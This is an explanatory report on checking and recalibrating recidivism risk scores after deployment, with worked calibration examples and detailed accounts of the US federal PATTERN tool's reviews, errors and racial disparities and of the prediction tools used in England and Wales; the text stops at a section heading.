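# Revalidating Decision Models After Deployment: Lessons from Recidivism Risk Tools

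## How a risk score is checked and why it can stop being accurate

A decision model is a rule, usually a statistical one, that helps an institution decide what to do about a person, such as whether to grant parole or send a doctor to a bedside. Its developers fit the rule to records of people whose outcomes they already know, then validate it by testing it on other records. Revalidation repeats that test after adoption, on people the model has scored in use. It matters because a model that predicted well in its first year can predict badly ten years later, even if the model itself has not changed.

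Criminal justice agencies have run such tests since the 1970s on tools that predict recidivism, meaning a return to crime after an arrest, a conviction or a release from prison. A recidivism risk tool adds up a few facts about a person into a score and links that score to an estimated chance of a later event, such as a new arrest within two years. One of the oldest is the Salient Factor Score of the US Parole Commission, which decided when federal prisoners could leave prison early. The Commission's predecessor piloted the score in 1972 and adopted it in October 1973. *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* (Maxfield, Harer and colleagues, 2005) reproduces the 1998 version, which has six items.

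| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| A. Prior convictions | None 3; one 2; two or three 1; four or more 0 |
| B. Prior spells in custody of more than 30 days | None 2; one or two 1; three or more 0 |
| C. Age at the current offence | 26 or over 3; 22 to 25 2; 20 or 21 1; 19 or under 0. Minus one point for four prior spells in custody and two for five or more, but never below 0 |
| D. Three years free of custody before the offence | Yes 1; no 0 |
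| E. On probation, on parole, in custody or escaped at the time | No 1; yes 0 |
| F. Aged 41 or over | 1, if the total so far is 9 or less |

Higher totals mean lower risk here, the reverse of most tools. A 23-year-old was on parole at the time of the new offence and had two prior convictions, one of which led to six months in jail that ended a year before that offence. This person scores 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4. The Commission sorted totals into four bands: "very good" (8 to 10), "good" (6 or 7), "fair" (4 or 5) and "poor" (0 to 3). The 23-year-old is therefore a fair risk, while a 42-year-old with the same record scores 6 and is a good risk. The score at which a person moves from one band to the next is called a cut-point.

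Decision-makers use the band. At the Parole Commission, it added between 0 and 3 points to a total that guided the release date, and officials could override it. In Virginia, the tool is a worksheet in the sentencing guidelines that judges receive before they sentence someone for a felony. It covers people whose main offence is a drug or property crime, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data*. According to *Risk Assessment A New Approach to Sentencing Non Violent Offenders*, the worksheet is used to identify people whom the guidelines would otherwise send to prison or jail but who have the lowest chance of a new felony conviction, and to recommend them for an alternative. Other courts use scores to decide whom to release before trial, and probation offices use them to set how closely to supervise someone. The sociologist Robert Sampson (2026)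 adds that criminal history information is also used in hiring, tenant screening and occupational licensing.

### Ranking people and getting the rates right

Checking whether a tool works means measuring two separate things. One is discrimination, which is how well the scores rank people who go on to have the event above those who do not. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a riskier score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In a sample of 6,062 people sentenced in US federal courts in fiscal year 1992, Maxfield and colleagues found an AUC of 0.73 for the Salient Factor Score and 0.70 for the criminal history points that federal judges use. Much of the gap came from age, which the criminal history points leave out.

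A risk score can predict reasonably well overall even if one of its items contributes nothing. In the same data, Item B, the count of spells in custody, added nothing once the other five items were included, and its weight had the wrong sign. The researchers suspected that it overlapped too much with Item C.

Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed rates. In an example from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Validation*, if people released from a correctional facility have a predicted risk of 40%, about 40 out of 100 of them should reoffend. Hanson's *Assessing the Calibration of Actuarial Risk Scales* (2017) discusses a simple summary of calibration called the E/O index, which is the expected number of reoffenders divided by the observed number. A value above 1 means that the tool predicted more reoffenders than were observed. Recidivism researchers settled on ways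 to measure how well a tool ranks people by risk long before they turned to agreeing on calibration statistics, and Helmus and Babchishin's *Primer on Risk Assessment and the Statistics Used to Evaluate Its Accuracy* (2017) still found no consensus on the latter.

The AUC does not measure calibration, because it uses only the order of the scores. It also barely depends on the base rate, the share of a population that has the event during the follow-up period. These properties make it useful for comparing tools but poor for detecting when a tool's risk estimates have become inaccurate. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a test of two British formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. With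 a cut-point of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

So a calibration error does its damage at the cut-point, where an inflated number becomes a decision about someone. (Cut-points cause a different trouble as well: when two groups have different base rates, even a tool that is calibrated for both will in general make errors at different rates in each.)

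### What happens when everyone's odds fall

Many risk tools are logistic models, which work on the log-odds of the event. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a risk of 20% is odds of 0.25 and a risk of 50% is odds of 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. The model has the form

log-odds = intercept + (weight 1 × factor 1) + (weight 2 × factor 2) + …

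The weights set how much each fact about the person matters, and the intercept sets the general level of risk. A points table is the same weighted sum with rounded weights and no intercept, so somebody has to supply the level separately by looking up how many people with each total reoffended in the past.

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people, giving 600 of them a 20% risk of reoffending and 400 a 50% risk. The predicted number of reoffenders is 120 + 200 = 320. Then crime falls, and everyone's odds of reoffending fall by a third. The lower-risk group's odds go from 0.25 to 0.167, a true rate of 14.3%, and the higher-risk group's odds go from 1 to 0.667, a true rate of 40%.

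| | People | Predicted rate | Predicted to reoffend | True rate | Actually reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower group | 600 | 20% | 120 | 14.3% | 86 |
| Higher group | 400 | 50% | 200 | 40% | 160 |
| All | 1,000 | 32% | 320 | 24.6% | 246 |

The tool now overpredicts by 30% (320 / 246 = 1.30), but its AUC barely changed, from 0.665 before the change to 0.666 after it. A reviewer who looked only at the AUC would pass the tool. An agency that detained everyone with a predicted risk of 45% or more would then keep detaining 400 people, all of whom now have a risk below 45%.

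The gap is far too big to be due to chance. Among 1,000 people, the number who reoffend would typically differ from the predicted 320 by about 14 in either direction, but here it fell short by 74. Among 100 people, the tool would predict 32 reoffenders and there would be about 25. Chance alone typically shifts that number by between 4 and 5, so nobody could be sure whether the tool was inaccurate. This is why small agencies have trouble checking their own tools. Van Calster and McLernon's group cite a suggested minimum of 200 people with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve.

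When everyone's odds have changed by the same factor, the score is easy to correct. Here, the correction is to subtract 0.405, the natural log of 1.5, from every log-odds. The lower group's log-odds go from −1.386 to −1.792, a probability of 14.3%, and the higher group's go from 0 to −0.405, a probability of 40%. This is the simplest form of recalibration, which changes the model's intercept but not its weights. Cutting every probability by the same percentage would not work, because the lower group's risk fell by 29% and the higher group's by only 20%.

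An analyst who estimates the 0.405 shift by comparing the overall rates, 24.6% observed and 32% predicted, would get an odds ratio of 0.692 instead of the true 0.667. Multiplying everyone's odds by 0.692 would leave the tool predicting 252 reoffenders when there were 246. This happens because the odds ratio for a whole population is generally not the odds ratio for each person in it, a problem discussed in *Minding non-collapsibility of odds ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models* (2021). Fitting the shift by regression avoids the problem, but the shortcut is often good enough. In a case from that paper, a model for pain after surgery predicted an average risk of 57.7% in a new group of patients where the actual rate was 36.1%, and multiplying everyone's odds by 0.414 greatly improved its calibration.

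That regression has a second number in it. The analyst fits

actual log-odds = α + β × predicted log-odds

where α is the calibration intercept and β the calibration slope. A perfect tool has α = 0 and β = 1; the tool in the example has α = −0.405 and β = 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With β = 0.5 and α = 0, people whom the tool puts at 20% really reoffend at 33%, those at 50% are right, and those at 80% reoffend at 67%. The average may look fine while the top and bottom are both wrong. Multiplying all the log-odds by 0.5 corrects the rates, but the AUC will have dropped and recalibration cannot bring it back, since the factors separate people less well than they used to.

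*Dynamic Updating of Clinical Survival Prediction Models in a Rapidly Changing Environment* (2023) reports a pattern much like the worked example in simulated data with drifting event rates. When a model was left unchanged, its intercept moved further from zero at each check. Its slope stayed within 0.02 of 1, and its ranking was about as good as that of continually updated versions.

The best evidence on how real-world change affects arrest predictions comes from *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023), which used a long-running study of 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. The researchers trained models on participants born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to participants born in the mid-1990s. A model with a few classic risk factors overpredicted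 the younger group's arrests by about 89%, and one with 35 factors overpredicted them by 56%. The overprediction appeared among Black, Latino and white participants. Adding earlier arrests as a factor reduced the overprediction but did not eliminate it.

They also fitted the same logistic model to each group separately and compared the results:

| Term in the model | Born 1979–1988 | Born mid-1990s |
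|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.770 | −1.696 |
| Male | 0.651 | 0.615 |
| Low self-control | 0.300 | 0.325 |
| Single caregiver | 0.162 | 0.675 |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | −0.498 | 0.453 |

The intercept fell by 0.93, more than twice the shift in the worked example. Being male and having low self-control mattered about as much as before, but having a single caregiver mattered far more, and having an immigrant caregiver went from lowering the predicted risk to raising it. Correcting everyone's log-odds by the same amount can't fix these changes in the weights, so the model has to be retrained, meaning its weights are estimated again from newer data. The smaller model also ranked people less accurately, with an AUC of 0.73 on the older group and 0.67 on the younger. Across eight comparisons, the old and new models agreed on an average of only about 53% of the people in the riskiest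 quarter.

The participants were a cross-section of Chicago children, so I agree with the researchers that the drift might be smaller or different among people already in the criminal justice system.

### Why tools lapse

The best-documented reason a risk score stops being accurate is a change in the base rate. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, which learn outcomes quickly and record them. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) recount the history of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while EuroSCORE's average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Surgeons were operating on older and sicker patients, which raised the predictions, but they were also getting better at keeping those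 patients alive. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend.

Some drift is smaller. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports only modest overprediction from a heart-risk model as cardiovascular disease became rarer in British general practice.

The Public Policy Institute of California found that younger generations in the state were less likely to be arrested, and concluded that risk tools need adjusting. But the people who were arrested were offending somewhat more often than before, so lowering everyone's odds uniformly would not account for that increase.

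The base rate can also change because an agency starts to see different people. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, if nobody's risk changes but a new law diverts minor cases, the tool might now score 300 people at 20% and 700 at 50%. The base rate would rise from 32% to 41%. The tool would stay perfectly calibrated because its scores already reflect the difference between the groups, but its AUC would drop from 0.67 to 0.63 because the people it scores are more alike. A reviewer who relied on the AUC would reject a tool whose probabilities were still accurate. In practice, a new mix of people usually also differs in ways the factors do not capture, and then calibration worsens too.

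A risk score can become less accurate when the meaning of one of its inputs changes. Sampson, writing in the magazine Vital City, reports that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020 and arrests for disorder by nearly 100%. A tool that counts prior arrests treats a 1995 arrest and a 2020 arrest the same, though police made such arrests far more freely in 1995. An input's meaning can also change when the people who record it change their habits. In one set of ovarian tumour patients that Van Calster and Steyerberg's group describe, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because some asked more carefully than others. More careful recording can make a model worse if its developers fitted the weights to careless records.

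Recidivism studies nearly always count arrests or convictions, which depend on police as well as on the people they arrest. Earlier work on the Chicago data found that changes in behaviour and changes in enforcement each explained roughly half of the difference in arrests between generations. Drug policing alone cannot account for the overprediction, because leaving out drug arrests made almost no difference to it. Maxfield and colleagues also warn that local agencies did not always send the results of arrests to the FBI, so its files undercounted convictions. If those agencies start reporting properly, measured recidivism will rise even if no one's conduct changes.

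The last cause is that the program that computes the score may not match the formula that researchers validated. A programmer may type a weight wrongly, drop a factor, or mix up two codes. The federal scores above show how easily this could happen, since a high Salient Factor Score means low risk and a high total of criminal history points means high risk. A program that confused the two directions would turn an AUC of 0.73 into 0.27, and anyone who checked would notice. A program that gave the Item F point to everyone over 31 would do less obvious harm and could run for years. To find such a fault, a reviewer needs the scores that the program produced and the facts that went into them, because scores recomputed from the published formula will not contain the error.

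In real cases, several causes operate together. Using the tool can add another, because officials may respond to a high score in ways that change whether the event occurs. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) lists this kind of feedback for hospitals, alongside changes in patients, prevalence, measurement and workflow.

### Waiting for the outcome

All of these checks need known outcomes. Label delay is the time between a prediction and when its outcome is known. For a tool that predicts arrest within two years, this delay is at least two years, plus the time the records take to arrive.

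In the federal study, more than twelve years passed between sentencing and publication. Its subjects were sentenced between October 1991 and September 1992. The analysis included only those released by June 1999, so that each had two years in the community by June 2001. The researchers waited until October 2001 to collect the FBI records, to give states time to report, and published in January 2005. Even so, the analysis excluded 14.7% of the sample, mostly people who were still in prison or had not been out for two years. They had long sentences and disproportionately long criminal histories, so the study tested the score least thoroughly on the group that parole boards worry about most.

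Suppose everyone's odds in the worked example fell in January 2024. If the tool predicts arrest within two years, the first complete evidence of the change would arrive in early 2026, after the agency had made two more years of decisions with inflated numbers. Reviewers can count arrests within six months instead, but that leaves fewer arrests to count, and a tool may be accurate over six months but not over two years.

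Delay does not justify how long agencies go between updates. The Parole Commission revalidated and updated its score about every five years. Montana and colleagues note that tools commonly go ten years or more without an update, and that New York City used the same tool, built in 2003 to predict missed court dates, until 2020.

### Rescoring a person is a different job

Revalidating a tool means checking whether its formula still assigns the right risk to the facts about a person. Agencies sometimes answer questions about old tools by saying that they reassess people regularly. This is worth doing, but it only updates those facts, for example when someone has lost his job or started drinking again.

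The best evidence on rescoring comes from a Canadian study, *Dynamic Risk Scales Decay Over Time*, in which Lee, Babchishin and colleagues examined two tools for men convicted of sexual offences. ACUTE-2007 has seven items that can change within days, such as access to victims, and adds five to ten minutes to a meeting with a probation officer. STABLE-2007 has thirteen items for traits that change more slowly, such as impulsivity, and requires an interview of up to two hours. The researchers followed 795 men from the project that had produced the tools and 4,221 men under supervision in British Columbia. The British Columbia men's own probation officers had scored them about 14 times each on ACUTE-2007.

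The researchers measured ranking with Harrell's C, a relative of the AUC that gives the chance that, of two people, the one with the higher score reoffends sooner. In British Columbia, the C for any kind of reoffending was 0.71 when officers had updated the ACUTE-2007 score within 30 days and 0.68 when the score could be up to 180 days old. For STABLE-2007, it fell from 0.75 to 0.70. The drop for sexual reoffending looked steeper, from 0.79 to 0.70, but the 30-day figure is based on only 24 men and could plausibly lie between 0.62 and 0.97. The researchers recommend rescoring ACUTE-2007 at every meeting or at least every 30 days, and STABLE-2007 every six months. Old scores still had some value, and even a man's first score ranked him better than chance.

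Rescoring would not have helped the tool in the worked example. If officers rescored all 1,000 people and found that nothing about them had changed, the tool would again put 600 at 20% and 400 at 50%, and so predict that 320 people will reoffend, when only 246 will. Recalibration alone is not enough either, because even a perfectly recalibrated formula will misjudge a man whose score dates from before he lost his job. Lee and colleagues tested only how well scores rank people, and they write that little is known about how a new score should change the estimate of a person's absolute risk. That estimate should normally fall the longer someone goes without offending, so a probation officer can rescore someone every month and still report a percentage that is too high.

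## PATTERN, the US federal prison tool that the law says must be reviewed every year

The First Step Act, which became law in December 2018, requires the Attorney General to "review, validate, and release publicly" the federal prisons' risk assessment system every year. Each review must include a statistical validation, an account of any changes, and a comparison of reoffending rates among similarly classified prisoners to find "unwarranted disparities" between demographic groups. The Act also requires the Department of Justice to reduce such disparities as far as it can.

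The Federal Bureau of Prisons uses the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN) to score the people in its custody. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, hires outside consultants for the annual review, chiefly Rhys Hester of Clemson University and Ryan Labrecque of RTI International.

### What a score decides

PATTERN consists of four points tables. Two predict general recidivism, meaning any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years of release (traffic offences don't count, except drunk driving). The other two predict a rearrest for violence. Men and women have separate tables. These are the heaviest items in the men's general table, from the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024):

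| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | 25 or under 35; 26 to 29 28; 30 to 40 21; 41 to 50 14; 51 to 60 7; over 60 0 |
| Criminal history points, as federal judges count them | 0 or 1 0; 2 or 3 8; 4 to 6 16; 7 to 9 24; 10 to 12 32; 13 or more 40 |
| Prison programmes completed | None 0; one −3; two or three −6; four to ten −9; eleven or more −12 |

Smaller items cover education, drug treatment, violence, escapes and misconduct in prison. A total of 5 or less means minimum risk, 6 to 39 low, 40 to 54 medium and 55 or more high. For example, a 28-year-old man gets 28 points for his age, 16 for having five criminal history points, −2 for a high school diploma, 0 for an untreated drug problem and 1 for an old misconduct report. His total is 43, which is medium. Completing one programme would lower it to 40, and a second would lower it to 37, which is low. Turning 30 would lower it from 43 to 36 even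 if he completed no programmes. The Bureau also scores him on the violence table and uses the higher of the two categories.

The risk category affects how soon someone leaves prison. Under the Act, eligible prisoners earn 10 days of time credit for every 30 days of programmes. People at minimum or low risk whose risk has not risen over two consecutive assessments earn 5 more, which gives them about 180 days of credit over a year instead of about 120. Credits let people move earlier to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release, but those at medium or high risk must petition the warden before they can use theirs.

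The Bureau's practice differs from the statute. According to *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the Bureau awards credits for being in "earning status", so a prisoner can collect them without attending a class. *Earned, Not Applied* (2026), from the advocacy site BOP Reform, cites the Bureau's count of 78,973 people eligible for credits in February 2026 and GAO's finding that the Bureau had not applied all the credits of 21,190 out of 29,934 people due for a halfway house or home confinement.

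Some people cannot change their category enough for it to matter. The opinion in *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (2025), a federal case in Virginia, describes a prisoner whose general score fell from 68 to 55 in a year but was still in the high category by one point. He calculated that every programme open to him would get him only to medium.

### The errors in version 1.2

The Act allowed 210 days to produce the tool, and a government shutdown took up some of that time. The institute's contractors released a first version in July 2019. After public comment, they dropped two items, age at first conviction and voluntary surrender, to reduce racial disparities. The Bureau began using version 1.2 in January 2020.

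Hester and Labrecque started work that August with the developers' data and code. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that three items had the wrong points and one cut-point was wrong. The women's violence table, for example, gave up to 20 points for criminal history instead of 10. It also describes more serious mistakes in the data behind the weights. The developers had measured age and eleven other items on the day of release, but staff score them at assessments before release. They had also counted joining a programme as completing it, and each day of work in the prison industries as a separate work programme.

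The consultants corrected the records and reran the developers' method, which changed 37 of the 60 weights. They then compared the two sets of scores for the 130,669 people in custody on 28 November 2020. About one in ten changed category. Of these, 5,130 men and 348 women moved across the boundary between low and medium, where the extra credit starts. Version 1.2 had rated 2,337 of those men too low and 2,793 too high.

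The Bureau first corrected the wrong points and the cut-point, which meant rescoring 1,745 people. The report had originally promised to reassess 14,170 people, everyone whose category would change under the rebuilt tool. The institute withdrew that figure because the Attorney General had not approved the new weights. Until the spring of 2022, the Bureau therefore kept using weights that its own department knew were wrong. The consultants also postponed the validation, so the first annual review did not include one.

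According to the report, the pandemic had halted most programmes, so the errors had not deprived anyone of time credits. But the report also mentions that the Bureau was using PATTERN scores, among other factors, to choose whom to send to home confinement during the pandemic. It does not estimate how many of those decisions the errors affected.

The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes a later check by the Bureau's research office, which calculated everyone's category by computer and compared it with the one staff had worked out by hand. More than 20% did not match, about twice the share the faulty weights had misplaced. Staff had recorded only the final category, so the researchers had to pull paper files to see what had gone wrong. Most mistakes involved complicated items such as misconduct reports and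 programmes. The Bureau automated the scoring in August 2021.

The same exercise produced version 1.3. The consultants re-estimated the weights from corrected records of 150,592 people released between fiscal 2009 and 2013, then tested the result on people released later and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79. The department adopted version 1.3 in April 2022.

### The August 2024 review

The National Institute of Justice's most recent review follows people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. The reviewers began with 42,717 people, after leaving out anyone with a detainer (a request from another authority to hold the person) or a recorded death within three years. They excluded 2,424 more, mostly people who entered prison before September 2006 and whose intake records did not fit the current items. That left 40,293 people, of whom 35,136 were men and 5,157 were women.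 The Bureau did not start using PATTERN until 2020, so none of them had received a score in prison, and the reviewers calculated their scores afterwards from old records.

Scores from the last assessment before release gave AUCs from .745 to .776 across all four tables and follow-ups of one, two and three years. Scores from the first assessment gave .709 to .748. The earlier scores also matter because people earn credits based on them for years.

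This is how many people in each category reoffended within three years:

| Category on that table | Men, general | Men, violent | Women, general | Women, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 9.6% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 1.9% |
| Low | 31.4% | 10.3% | 33.7% | 7.3% |
| Medium | 58.9% | 21.1% | 55.8% | 17.1% |
| High | 77.5% | 38.7% | 69.7% | 21.4% |
| Everyone | 46.8% | 18.9% | 31.4% | 5.5% |

The rates rise at every step, so the categories separate people by risk. But most men in the high category for violence had no violent rearrest. In the general tables, 64% of the women who reoffended had been in the minimum or low category, compared with 30% of the men who reoffended.

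The Act requires the tool to be based on factors that can change in prison, so the reviewers also compared first and last scores. The average man's general score fell by 7.5 points, of which 2.4 came from getting older. Men who moved to a lower category reoffended less (35.5%) than men who stayed in the same one (47.4%). This difference is weak evidence of whether the programmes work, because the men who complete them may have been less likely to reoffend anyway.

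The review does not check calibration. It reports observed reoffending rates without predicted rates, so an E/O index cannot be calculated from it. The overall rates are somewhat reassuring, since 47.7% of the people whose data were used to set the weights reoffended and 44.8% of the 2019 group did. But the 2019 group had a larger share of people with 13 or more criminal history points (17.0%, compared with 13.4%) and a smaller share under 26 (8.2%, compared with 14.3%). Without predicted rates, there is no way to tell whether 44.8% matches what the tool predicted for the 2019 group.

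### The same score, different rates

Differential prediction means that the same score goes with different observed rates in different groups. The reviewers test for it by fitting four logistic regressions to each points table. The first predicts reoffending from race and ethnicity alone and the second from the score alone. The third uses both:

log-odds of reoffending = intercept + (weight × score) + a constant for the person's group

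White people are the comparison group, so their constant is zero. If another group's constant is close to zero, a given score means about the same thing for both groups. A negative constant means that the group reoffends less than white people with the same score, so the tool overpredicts its risk relative to theirs. The fourth regression lets the weight on the score differ by group, to test whether the gap widens or narrows as scores rise.

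For Black men on the general table, the constant corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.71. At a score where 50% of white men reoffend, about 42% of Black men do. The reviewers also average these gaps over everyone in the sample, which gives the following differences in percentage points:

| Compared with white people with the same score | Men, general | Women, general | Men, violent | Women, violent |
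|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 | +4.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 | +1.3 | +0.9* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9* | −2.1* | −3.3* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 | +1.4* | +2.2* |

\* Not statistically significant. The sample had only 96 Asian women.

The general tables overpredict for Black, Hispanic and Asian people and underpredict heavily for Native Americans, while the violence tables underpredict somewhat for Black people. The fourth regression showed mostly no effects, which suggests that the gaps are similar at low and high scores.

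The review's appendix gives the number of men in each category by group, from which one can calculate what the general categories meant in practice:

| Men who reoffended within three years | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 20% | 56% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 53% | 78% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 80% | 87% |

Native American men in the low category reoffended about as often as Black men in the medium category. If the violence table did not change their categories, the Native American men could earn the extra five days and the Black men could not. The AUC does not show this disparity. It was .753 for Black men and .734 for Native American men, both strong by the reviewers' standard.

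The consultants got much the same result when they ran the test on the original data, so the errors in version 1.2 don't explain the problem, and correcting the weights neither caused nor solved it. Every version gives people of the same sex the same points for the same facts, so if some items add more points than one group's risk warrants, the tool will overpredict reoffending for that group. The reviewers do not say which items are responsible. Criminal history is a likely cause for Black men, because only 12% were in its lowest band, against 33% of white men, and each higher band adds 8 points. On the general table, 59% of Black men were rated medium or high risk, against 38% of white men, though their reoffending rates were closer, at 50.0% and 43.2%. But criminal history can't be the whole explanation, because half of the Asian men were in the lowest band and the tool overpredicted for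 them even more.

For Black men, the gap also grew over time. The consultants found no significant gap among those released in fiscal 2014 and 2015, but found gaps of 2 points for 2016, 3 for 2017 and 6.6 for 2019. This looks like calibration drift in one group, and the reviewers suggest that changes in arrest rates may have contributed. For Black women, by contrast, the tool already overpredicted in the data its developers used.

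### Cut-points, new models and reconvictions

The Attorney General has made one change in response. In April 2022, when the department adopted version 1.3, it also raised the cut-point between low and medium risk on both general tables. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) reports that this made more people eligible for extra credit, including a greater proportion of minority prisoners. Disparities shrank in every comparison between groups except the one between white and Hispanic women. The department acknowledged that moving a cut-point does not correct the scores. For example, a Black man and a white man with 38 points are now both classified as low risk, but the white man is still more likely to reoffend.

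The institute has also looked for a better model. In 2022 it consulted eight academics about new statistical methods, and in 2023 Greg Ridgeway, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, joined the team. It has not published a revised model. One difficulty is that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness when groups reoffend at different rates. A separate constant for each group would close the gaps in the first table, but it would give people different scores because of their race.

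Several advocates and researchers the department consulted in September 2022 wanted PATTERN to count convictions instead of arrests. In September 2023 the Bureau announced a partnership with a data science programme at the University of California, Berkeley, to build a reconviction measure. In January 2026 GAO reported that it was still too soon to tell whether the Berkeley researchers could collect and use the data.

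The argument for the change is that an arrest records a decision by the police, who may be wrong about the person or quicker to arrest in some neighbourhoods. A conviction at least requires a plea or proof in court. But convictions take longer, which adds to the label delay, and there are fewer of them. Only 285 women in the 2019 group had a violent rearrest, and fewer will have had a violent conviction. Gaps in the FBI's court records would lower the count further.

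Using reconvictions instead of rearrests probably would not fix the overprediction either. If police arrest Black men more readily than white men for the same conduct, rearrests exaggerate how often Black men reoffend. Black men still had fewer rearrests than white men with the same general score, so the overprediction would be even larger if measured against actual offending. Reconvictions might help indirectly if weights estimated from them treated the groups more evenly, but the institute has not been able to test this. The argument for reconvictions is stronger for the violence tables, where Black men had more rearrests than white men with the same score, because biased arrests could account for some or all of that gap.

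### Four reviews in eight years

Annual review has done some good. Within months of getting the data, the consultants found mistakes that the developers, an expert committee and a round of public comment had missed. The published reviews are detailed enough for outsiders to do their own calculations, and each one reports the gaps between groups.

The reviews have also been slow. They came out in January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024, with each interval longer than the last. Everyone in the latest review had left prison by the end of September 2019, almost five years before it appeared. The three-year follow-up accounts for all but 23 months of that time. The reviewers could have reported sooner, because they also compared groups using one and two years of follow-up and found substantively similar results. A yearly report on one-year outcomes, with the three-year figures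 to follow, would have shown the growing gap for Black men much earlier.

The law also did not require anyone to change the tool when a gap reached a particular size. Overprediction for Black men roughly doubled between the 2017 and 2019 groups, and the tool's weights are still based on data from people released between 2009 and 2013.

More basically, all the validations so far have used people released before PATTERN existed, with scores that researchers calculated afterwards. These tests could not have caught the 20% of risk categories that staff assigned incorrectly by hand. In one known mismatch, the Bureau counts people on the waiting list for a high school equivalency course as enrolled, while the validated version does not, a difference worth 1 point on the men's general table and 3 on the women's.

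The next review was supposed to fix this. It was to cover releases from October 2019 to September 2020, the first group to include people the Bureau had scored with PATTERN in prison. The pandemic would have complicated the results, because it changed both early releases and policing. The three-year follow-up for that group ended in September 2023. By December 2026 it had also ended for the next three years' releases, but no review had appeared since August 2024. *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025) is a journal article on the tool and does not replace the review that the law requires the department to publish on its website.

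GAO concluded in January 2026 that the department had validated PATTERN annually, as required, even though the latest review it could cite was 17 months old. A separate duty to send Congress a yearly report on the whole First Step Act lapsed in 2025. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a First Step Act office to oversee time credits and programmes, but its listed duties do not include revalidating the risk tool. GAO named version 1.3 as the current tool, and the department has not announced a replacement. Prisoners are therefore still earning credits under a 2021 formula. The department has not yet published how well the scores that the Bureau actually gave people predicted what they did after release.

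## England and Wales, where the Ministry of Justice tested eleven predictors at once

His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), which runs the prisons of England and Wales and supervises offenders in the community, uses several prediction tools, whereas the US Bureau of Prisons scores everyone with one. Analysts at HMPPS's parent department, the Ministry of Justice, built the tools at different times. Craik, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Revalidation*, counted twelve, eight of them in use, and tested eleven against the later behaviour of people under supervision in 2018. They left out OGP1, which predicts non-violent offending, because no HMPPS procedure relies on it. The researchers work for the Ministry, and one of them, Philip Howard, developed several of the tools.

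### What the tools predict and who gets a score

Each tool estimates the chance of a proven reoffence, meaning one that leads to a conviction or a formal caution, within one or two years. These are the tools that were both in use and in the study:

| Tool | What it predicts | Who gets a score | Data used to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGRS3 (Offender Group Reconviction Scale) | Almost any offence | Everyone | January to March 2002 |
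| OVP1 (OASys Violence Predictor) | Violence, broadly defined | People with a full OASys assessment | 2002 to 2004 |
| RSR SNSV | Serious non-sexual violence, such as murder or wounding | Everyone | 2005 to 2008 |
| OSP/C | Contact sexual offences | Men with a sexual offence on record | Assessments up to March 2008 |
| OSP/I | Offences involving indecent images of children | Men with a sexual offence on record | Assessments up to March 2008 |
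| RSR (Risk of Serious Recidivism) | Any offence covered by the previous three | Everyone | The sum of those three scores |

OASys, the Offender Assessment System, is a long structured assessment of matters such as housing, drug use and attitudes. Only 55% of the people in the study had a full assessment, so the rest had no prediction for ordinary violence. OVP1's definition of violence is very wide, including criminal damage, drunkenness and begging, which helps explain why more than a third of the people it scores go on to commit an offence that counts as violent.

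HMPPS uses the scores to decide how closely to supervise people and whom to put on rehabilitation programmes. Howard and Dixon (2013), in *Identifying change in the likelihood of violent recidivism*, describe programme places as scarce, so a score could determine who got one. Between 2014 and 2021, RSR also helped determine whether the public probation service or a contracted company supervised a person. Craik and colleagues write that no one had published a study of RSR's development or validation before theirs.

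Because RSR is a plain sum, an error in one component changes the total by the same amount. A man with a 1.5% risk of serious violence, a 1.0% risk of a contact sexual offence and a 0.3% risk of an images offence has an RSR of 2.8%, just inside the lowest band, which ends at 3%. If his risk of a contact sexual offence is really 2%, his RSR should be 3.8%, which is in the next band up.

### How the study graded them

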